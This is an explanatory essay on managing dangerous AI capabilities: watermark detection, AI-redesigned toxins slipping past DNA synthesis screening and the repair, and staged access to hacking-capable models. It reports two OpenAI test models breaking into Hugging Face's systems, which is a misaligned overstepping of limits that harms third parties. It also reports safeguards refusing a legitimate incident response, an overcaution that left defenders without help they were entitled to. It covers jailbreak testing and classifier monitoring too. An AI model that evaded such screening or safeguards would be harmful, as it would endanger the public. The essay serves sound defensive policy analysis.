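Knott and colleagues expected a continuing contest with people trying to evade detectors, but argued that the rule would still make the public safer. Most people who pass off AI text as their own are not skilled at evading detection. A student short of time may paste in an answer unchanged, and a company filling a website with cheap articles may not rewrite each one.

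Suppose that AI wrote 500 of the 1,000 essays a university receives, and that 400 of these came unaltered from services that watermark their text. A detector that catches 95% of those 400 finds 380, or about three-quarters of all the AI-written essays. If it flags no human-written essays, AI wrote 120 of the 620 it leaves unflagged. A teacher who treated every unflagged essay as honest work would be wrong about one time in five.

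The detector is probably still worth having for the university, because each essay causes limited harm and finding three-quarters of the AI-written ones removes much of the problem. A social media company can benefit in the same way from labeling most of its AI content. The argument is much weaker for election interference or fraud, where a few capable people can cause most of the damage and have a strong reason to choose an unmarked model. If the 120 missed essays were instead forged recordings of a candidate, released the night before an election, catching the other 380 would do little to limit the harm.

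## The Paraphrase Project: repairing DNA screening before publication

A watermark helps only if the developer of an AI system adds it. A designed protein cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories order the DNA they need from a company, so protein design has another checkpoint. In autumn 2023, two Microsoft scientists found that AI-redesigned toxins could get past the software these companies use to check orders. They first told people who could repair the software, following a procedure from software security, and published the full study in *Science* two years later.

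### What DNA companies check

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids. A scientist who wants to study a protein sends a DNA sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days.

Companies that screen their orders check both the customer and the sequence. Their software compares the sequence with a database. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the software flags an order if the best match is a known sequence of concern, such as part of a toxin gene. Staff can then ask the customer about the order. Government lists of dangerous agents are not organized by sequence, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, so the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) has worked on a shared database.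 This industry group has more than 40 members in ten countries.

Comparing sequences works well for natural proteins, since those that do the same job usually have similar sequences. AI design tools weaken that connection because they can change many of a protein's amino acids while keeping nearly the same predicted shape. Microsoft compared this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Screening software that looks for familiar sequences may not recognize the result.

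The industry had already adapted to a milder version of this problem. Biologists often rewrite a gene so that another organism will produce the protein more efficiently. This changes the DNA but usually not the protein, so companies learned to compare proteins as well as DNA. An AI-redesigned protein can look unfamiliar in both comparisons.

### From the first test to the repair

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source tools to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. The variants existed only as sequences on a computer. Two large DNA providers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran them through their screening software, which missed them. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000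 variants of a toxin on his own product. He told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that it caught almost none (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

A White House biosecurity official called the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and formed a confidential group modeled on the emergency teams that respond to software flaws. Its members had to decide whom they could safely tell, and they reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included.

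That reasoning also strengthened the case for a quick repair. If specialists could repeat the experiment so easily, a capable attacker might also have found the flaw, and keeping quiet would not have protected anyone for long.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that developers patched the major screening platforms within a week or two. Beal had found that the variants still shared recognizable features with natural ricin, which his software could look for instead. But a patch designed around ricin might have worked only for ricin, so the team tested it on many other proteins.

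The larger test covered 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins subject to export controls or similar concern and ten came from viruses. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team generated 76,080 redesigned sequences with three open-source models and sent them to the developers of four screening tools.

Knowledge of the flaw spread in stages:

| Date | Who learned about it |
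|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | DNA providers, tool developers, officials and a few workshop participants |
| About July 2024 | IGSC members, who also learned where to get the updated software |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out sensitive details |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with further details available to approved researchers |

The first public account came about five months after the industry received the repair. This delay was an embargo, but it had no fixed deadline, and nobody outside the group could have forced a slow developer to act.

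### What the 97% measures

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection. News reports and companies usually quote a figure of 97%. Their preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, defines this as the average detection rate across the tools, counting only the variants that computer measures rated more likely to keep the natural protein's function.

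Many of the 76,080 sequences would probably have produced useless proteins, so the 97% is not a share of the full set. The team rated each variant on the software's confidence score for its predicted shape and on how closely that shape matched the original. A good screening tool should catch variants that score well on both measures, but flagging a broken protein mostly wastes staff time.

Before the repair, the tools performed very differently on these high-scoring variants. Wittmann said they flagged barely any in some cases. AIChE reports that the original tools missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences and each repaired version missed a few percent.

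An average can also hide a weak tool. In a hypothetical case where three tools each catch 99% of the variants and a fourth catches 91%, the average is 97%. But a company that relies on the fourth tool misses nine variants in every hundred, three times as many as the average suggests.

A detection rate also doesn't show how many harmless orders the software flags. Every false alarm takes up staff time and delays a scientist's work, and a company that gets too many may stop investigating them carefully. When the team retested the tools in 2026, one tool's original version flagged too many harmless sequences, but an alternative version from the same developer did better.

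Some of the paper's authors made or used the screening tools, so they could identify and repair the problem faster than outsiders, but they also had an interest in a good result. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center who was not an author, was more cautious in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025). He thought the improvements worked in the cases tested but did not solve the problem completely or in general.

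Even so, DNA screening has an advantage over the public text detectors of 2019, which attackers could privately test their articles against. Customers have to order DNA from a company, which may investigate them if an order looks suspicious. This advantage disappears if the company never checks who is buying.

### What *Science* printed and what IBBIS holds

Repairing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. The team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, but then spent 18 months to two years deciding how to release it. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave contradictory advice. Some opposed sharing any information that might contribute to a catastrophe, while others thought people needed that information to build defenses.

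The team eventually asked of each piece of information whether publishing it would make it easier to cause harm. This let them publish more than they had in the preprint. The *Science* paper describes how the team tested the tools and how the tools performed before and after the repair. The original study of ricin is in an appendix.

Some of the data and code are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, described three tiers:

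| Restricted material | How it could help someone planning harm |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | They would save the work of generating them |
| The sequences together with the screening results | They would also show which ones the tools missed |
| The computer code | It would provide the whole process ready-made |

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. IBBIS based the procedure on DNA companies' customer checks. It believes most researchers should be able to get access, so it looks mainly for reasons to refuse. An applicant without a recognized institution can explain why, and anyone IBBIS turns down receives the reasons and can challenge them.

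Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify information when the risk subsides and provides for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program indefinitely.

*Science* normally expects a paper to include or link to what other researchers need to check it. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Peer reviewers also asked for some of the details the team had withheld. Controlled access let the journal keep the study reproducible without making everything public. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.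 The 2012 plan to restrict the H5N1 papers failed because no organization would hold the full versions, but IBBIS had agreed to hold the restricted material for this paper before it was published.

The arrangement is not fully independent, because Microsoft funded IBBIS, which controls access to Microsoft's own study, and a member of IBBIS helped write the paper. An outsider who suspects that the team overstated its results must ask IBBIS for the data. The written reasons for refusal are a useful protection, and regularly publishing how many applicants IBBIS accepts and rejects would be another. A small university laboratory could not afford a similar endowment, so a journal that wanted to make tiered access routine would need shared funding.

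Declassification could be hard to judge because the sequences might stop being sensitive for either of two reasons. Every DNA company might be able to recognize them, or design tools might have become so good that any attacker could produce better ones. In the second case, publication would add little risk, but the danger to the public would have grown.

Valencia saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that this kind of defense is weak. He has a point, because the details of this flaw stayed sensitive after the repair, unlike those of a software flaw that nearly everyone has patched. The tools still missed some variants, and some companies did not screen at all. But the repair was useful despite these gaps, which are a good reason to give the remaining details only to people who need them.

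Other researchers want to control access earlier, before anyone trains an AI model on dangerous data. Euronews (2026) describes a proposal that would leave most biological data open but require stronger security checks for the most concerning information about pathogens. This could restrict what new models learn, which the IBBIS arrangement cannot do because it controls only the material from particular studies and leaves the design tools available to everyone.

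### Whether the redesigned proteins would work

No laboratory made any of the variants in the original study, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Even if a computer predicts that a protein will have the right shape, the real protein may not work.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) measured whether harmless proteins still worked after AI tools redesigned them. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Microsoft and Twist, chose tasks at three levels of difficulty. Many predictions looked convincing, but a similar predicted shape did not guarantee that a protein kept its activity.

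Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that the tools in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein to evade screening while keeping its activity. They also found that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money. An attacker would need to do the same testing, because a sequence that passes screening is useless if the protein it encodes is inactive.

These results make the original gap look less dangerous than it did after the first test. They also mean that some of the variants the repaired screening tools missed were probably harmless. But the laboratory study used stand-in proteins, and an unreliable design tool may still succeed occasionally, so the study doesn't directly estimate how many dangerous proteins could have passed screening before the repair, or still could.

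### Companies that screen poorly or not at all

Microsoft describes the patches as "adopted globally" but does not say how many companies installed them. The July 2024 notice went to members of the IGSC, so companies outside the consortium may have heard later. A company that uses one of the repaired tools can benefit from an update without understanding the flaw, as Chrome's users do, but a company that does no screening has no tool to update.

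NIST has run monthly screening tests since August 2025. Participating companies label 1,000 sequences, and NIST grades them on 400, of which 200 are known to be of concern and 200 are known to be safe. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* gives a median sensitivity of 0.9675 as of July 2026, so the typical participant flagged about 194 of the 200 sequences of concern. This is encouraging, but the tests measure basic screening, not detection of AI-redesigned proteins. The results also exclude companies that do not take part, which are likely to include those with the weakest screening.

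A small trial with real orders gave more mixed results. NIST needed DNA containing pieces of viral genomes for its work on diagnostic tests, and one company flagged the order and asked questions. NIST then placed the same order elsewhere and tracked twelve orders in all. Companies followed up on nine of them before supplying the DNA. They filled the other three without any follow-up because they did not screen the sequences, their software classified the sequences as safe, or they recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Recognizing a legitimate customer may be a reasonable basis for filling an order, so the three can't all be counted as failures.

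*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a much more worrying test, in which 36 of 38 companies shipped hazardous material to a fictitious customer. Better recognition of redesigned proteins would do little to fix such a widespread failure.

The value of the repair depends on how many dangerous variants the tool catches and how many companies use it. Suppose that 80% of companies use a tool that catches 97% of the relevant variants and the others do not screen. An attacker who chose a company at random would have about a 78% chance of being flagged (0.80 × 0.97). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could order from one of them and would not be flagged. Raising the detection rate from 97% to 99% would increase the first attacker's chance of being flagged by less than two percentage points and would make no difference to the second attacker.

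Some biosecurity groups therefore want to keep attackers from knowing which DNA providers screen their orders. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and argues that this can work if attackers cannot tell which ones do. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers. It also aims for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. But if weak companies' names stay secret, honest customers and funders cannot avoid them, so regulators at least need to know who they are.

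Laboratories could also bypass the synthesis companies by making DNA on benchtop machines. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the IGSC, told AIChE that US policy encourages equipment makers to screen their customers too. That screening happens when a laboratory buys the machine, while a synthesis company can check every order.

Screening remains mostly voluntary, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that companies apply it unevenly. A new US policy covers federally funded science but leaves it to Congress to cover other buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by a Republican and a Democratic senator in 2026, would make screening mandatory and create ways to check and enforce it. Microsoft supports the bill. *Nucleic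 acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that a US requirement could spread to other countries because foreign companies want access to the American market.

A mandatory rule seems more valuable now than another small improvement in the best tools. But it would have to be updated regularly, because a law that described the screening methods of 2023 in detail would have required companies to keep using software that missed redesigned toxins.

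### Newer design tools in 2026

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of the four repaired screening tools. Two performed well without further changes, and the developers of the other two had versions that improved on their first results. These results and the laboratory study convinced the team that the repaired tools worked against widely used design tools.

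The test reused only those variants from the original project that at least three of the four tools had already caught. It showed that the repair still worked under harder conditions, but it did not measure how the tools would handle designs from the newest AI models. Wittmann and colleagues judged that current models were still largely unable to produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They expect existing screening tools to become ineffective if future models can do so.

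The gap does not appear to have reopened, but the evidence is thinner for 2026 than for 2023. Diggans has called for a similar study every six months because the original design tools quickly became outdated. NIST has shown that laboratories can test large numbers of proteins fast enough to help. In one project it measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models. In another it tested about 40,000 and delivered the results in just over two months. These studies measured how well the enzymes worked, not whether screening tools would catch them, but researchers could combine both kinds of test using harmless proteins.

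Several teams are working on defenses that do not depend on recognizing known sequences. Screening software could try to predict what a protein does, but Wittmann and colleagues found no such system ready for everyday use. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has developed a way to check what users ask protein design tools to make. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a watermark for AI-designed proteins. Like a text watermark, it could identify only designs from tools that add it.

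The design tools that created the flaw were already public when Microsoft's team found it. A pairing rule that applied only to papers revealing a flaw would have covered the 2025 paper but not the earlier release of the tools. Alexanian wants AI developers to tell screening specialists about worrying new abilities before publication. The developer of a new protein design tool could give those specialists early access and postpone the release if their screening software failed. The first repair, in 2023, took only a week or two, so such an initial check might not delay useful research for long.

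## Cyber-capable models: giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic let about 50 organizations use a model it had trained to repair their software before the public could use anything similar. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Alexanian wants developers to do roughly the same for protein design. In September, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its new model, Astra, to trusted testers. Neither company could publish a single patch for every flaw its model could find. The models themselves were the best tools for finding those flaws, so protection depended on defenders using them first.

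### What the developer controls and keeps

Both programs are forms of structured access. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that an AI model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can offer the tool without sharing the file by running the model on its own servers and answering requests over the internet.

The developer can then decide who may use the model and for what. For GPT-3, a 2020 language model, OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, prohibited others such as spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, limit the number of requests, block customers who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

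The developer keeps the weights and the training code, because a customer who had them could retrain the model to remove its safeguards or pass it to someone the developer had turned away. Customers could also use the model's answers to train an imitation, which is another reason to limit requests.

Publishing a model with a piece missing is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. People either could not use it or found replacement code online and could use it for anything. Shevlane argues that developers cannot limit such a system to good uses by choosing how much information to release. He does not count OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, since anyone who downloaded a version could modify it freely.

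A paired countermeasure such as a browser patch can protect people even from attackers who don't use the developer's model, because it fixes the flaw regardless of how they found it. Access controls stop only people who need that particular model, and they lose their value once someone else offers the same ability without them. Anthropic could not have prepared the patches itself, because the flaws were in many programs with different owners and most were unknown until the model was used to find them. Early access gave those owners time to write the patches.

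### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

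Outside testers also found the model unusually capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

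The first organizations with access included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

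Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of similar strength once it had good enough safeguards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that Anthropic had not yet developed those safeguards and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. The two statements could both have been accurate if the last tests finished that week, but outsiders had no way to check what had changed.

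Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners on the same day. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests related to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older model answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on hacking tasks with these safeguards on, though the testers did not try to evade them. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. The AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse spread across many requests.

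Three days later, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Anthropic has since let more defenders use Mythos, sometimes without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a particular result. For example, a hospital's security team could receive a suggested patch from such a product but could not ask Mythos to write an attack. This is a stricter form of structured access than vetting alone because it limits what approved customers can do.

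Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for more direct access, at one of three levels, through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organizations.

### OpenAI's Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

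OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it also tested the model on 20 more recent ones from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

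OpenAI first gave these abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, a level of its program for approved security teams, once it was confident that the model helped them without making misuse too easy.

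On September 3, two days after announcing these limits, OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. Organizations in its Daybreak program got access first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed Astra for several weeks, but mainly to strengthen its own safeguards. On August 10, it had offered approved defenders an alternative, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the older model with fewer restrictions on security work.

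| Model | Who received the full cyber abilities first | When the public received a safeguarded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, on April 7 | After 63 days, as Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, on June 9 | The same day, as Fable 5 |
| Astra | A small group of testers, in September | Within days |

After the first release, the companies gave defenders little or no extra time. The public and the approved defenders received the same model at the same time, and the companies relied on safeguards to keep the public from using its most dangerous abilities. Unlike a head start, which ends on a particular day, that protection can last as long as the safeguards work.

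Astra's refusals alone would not reliably stop a persistent attacker. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten such requests to Astra, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also runs classifiers and monitors accounts, so these tests do not measure how often attackers get past all the safeguards together.

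### Reports are arriving faster than repairs

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI about what defenders did with their access. Its *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reported that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. The update did not include how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

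The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic scans this software directly and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The counts below cover flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
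| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports with no known patch tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, the total number of reports rose by about 149 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no new reports.

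This estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Outside security firms had not checked 3,225 of the reports, and some of those may be mistaken. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic also lowered its November totals after finding many duplicate reports. Even so, the backlog is large, and it doesn't include all the flaws waiting to be reported. Security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known.

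Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched. The average presumably covers only completed fixes.

Companies repairing their own code worked much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. They did not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report and accept a change. These flaws may have been easier to fix, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that defenders needed more people to make repairs more than they needed a stronger model.

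Anthropic has offered a further $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone who knows the program still has to check that each patch is correct and doesn't break anything. Paying maintainers for their time might reduce the backlog more, but Anthropic gave only $4 million in direct donations, much less than it offered in credits.

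Some reported flaws are also less serious than they first appear. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In one example, Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own information on software flaws, but the maintainers' lower ratings deserve weight because maintainers know their programs well. Inflated ratings can lead a maintainer who has time to fix only a few flaws to choose the wrong ones.

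### How long the head start lasted

A head start helps defenders only until attackers can find the same flaws by other means. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, but at least one company had a model close to that level sooner.

Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, so restricting the specialized version held back little of the skill this test measures. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a harder task, a simulated 32-step attack, in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in two.

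In July, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, the two models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later. By September, OpenAI had Astra, which could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was therefore probably three to five months. Criminals had not necessarily caught up, because OpenAI also put safeguards on its models.

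The ability also spread among Anthropic's models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, could outperform Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to vetted organizations in September, on a test of rediscovering known flaws. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 has safeguards for ordinary customers, but if someone stole its weights or found a reliable jailbreak, restricting Mythos would no longer make much difference.

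Open-weight models matter more because nobody can restrict copies that people have already downloaded, but there is little evidence on how close these models are to Mythos or Astra. Forlini reported that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help it respond to the July attack after Anthropic's models refused. That shows the model was useful to a professional security team in a real emergency. It does not show that the model matched Mythos or Astra, because investigating an attack is a different task from finding new flaws in a hardened browser.

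It does show how safeguards can hinder defenders. Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, so a request to analyze them can look like a request for help with hacking. Hugging Face had a legitimate and urgent need, but because of the safeguards it turned to a model that no American developer controlled. Vetting defenders in advance reduces this problem, but a company that didn't expect an attack may not have time to apply once one begins.

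### The August letter

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter on preparing for AI-enabled attacks. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* summarized the letter as a warning that organizations had only months to prepare.

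The signatories asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and to demand better security in what it buys, builds and uses. They wanted security companies to build AI tools that the operators of critical infrastructure could run, and governments to pay for defense and share information about threats. They also asked leading AI companies to provide funding, training and hands-on support. They wanted these companies to give defenders their most capable models during major attacks, which would have helped Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

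The signatories also saw an opportunity for defenders, who can now find weaknesses that have built up over many years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* quotes them on using "the defenders' window" to make digital systems much more secure. If maintainers can clear the backlog, and developers check new code with the same models before releasing it, attackers may eventually have fewer flaws to find than before these models existed.

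But the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. Many signatories sell the products they were recommending, and OpenAI considers sales to defenders an important source of revenue. The warning could still be right, since Anthropic's patch figures and OpenAI's rapid progress both suggest that time was short. But the letter would have been more useful if the AI companies had said how much they would pay for repairs, or how quickly a hospital under attack could expect to get access.

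### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. A smaller competitor without access could lose customers to them even if its staff were just as good.

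Access also favored certain countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access only in June. By then Anthropic had given access to about 200 organizations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

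Beginning with a small group made sense because each new member gives someone another chance to misuse the model or steal a password, and large software makers can protect people who never use the model by sending them ordinary updates. These updates help less with software built specifically for one hospital or water company. Security products that run Mythos in the background are a reasonable way to reach such organizations without vetting every employee.

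Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that releasing a model openly lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Open release may also benefit already powerful organizations the most, just as the police benefit most from widely available handcuffs. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing.

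This is a better answer to the case for open release than to the objection that developers shouldn't choose alone. The public had no more say over Glasswing than it would have had over an open release. Government involvement also has risks, as when the June order cut off defenders using Mythos 5 along with everyone else. A public body with published admission criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer than either a company or a sudden government order, provided it could decide quickly.

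Companies also decide how strict their safeguards are, and customers dislike refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic had adjusted Fable 5.1 so that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity. Better classifiers can interrupt legitimate work less often without letting through more attacks. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders could not tell how much of the change came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

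Independent checking remains limited. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic answers that publishing details before a patch would endanger users, the same reason software companies give for embargoes.

Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the report since publishing the hash. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether a flaw is serious or has been fixed. In late August, Garrity found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

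An auditor with access to the confidential reports could resolve such differences without publishing any of the flaws. The auditor could also count how many of the partners' ten thousand serious flaws now have patches, and how many of those patches have reached users.

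## Cryptography in 2026: publishing the fix and withholding the attack

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported new attacks in 2026 on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. NIST had already published replacement algorithms for the systems people use, but switching takes years, so the companies had to decide how much to reveal in the meantime. Google published the computing resources its attack requires but withheld the design, while Anthropic published two attacks in full. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to adopt the replacements but did not say which algorithms they had found weaknesses in.

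### A remedy that takes years to install

When a browser connects to a bank, it checks that the website is genuine and agrees with it on a secret code for the session. Both steps rely on public-key cryptography. The bank keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem too hard for any ordinary computer. In RSA, an older system, the problem is factoring a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and much shorter keys. It protects web traffic, messaging apps, electronic passports and Bitcoin.

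A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one. The countermeasure is NIST's post-quantum standards, which use other problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. To adopt them, every server, phone and payment terminal that uses the old keys needs new software, and some need new hardware.

### Google's proof without the circuit

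In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes finding a way, while working at Google, to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography by a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. This time he met objections to publishing. He thought a powerful enough quantum computer was unlikely within a few years but gave it more than a 10% chance, and some companies, especially hardware makers, might not switch to quantum-resistant cryptography in time.

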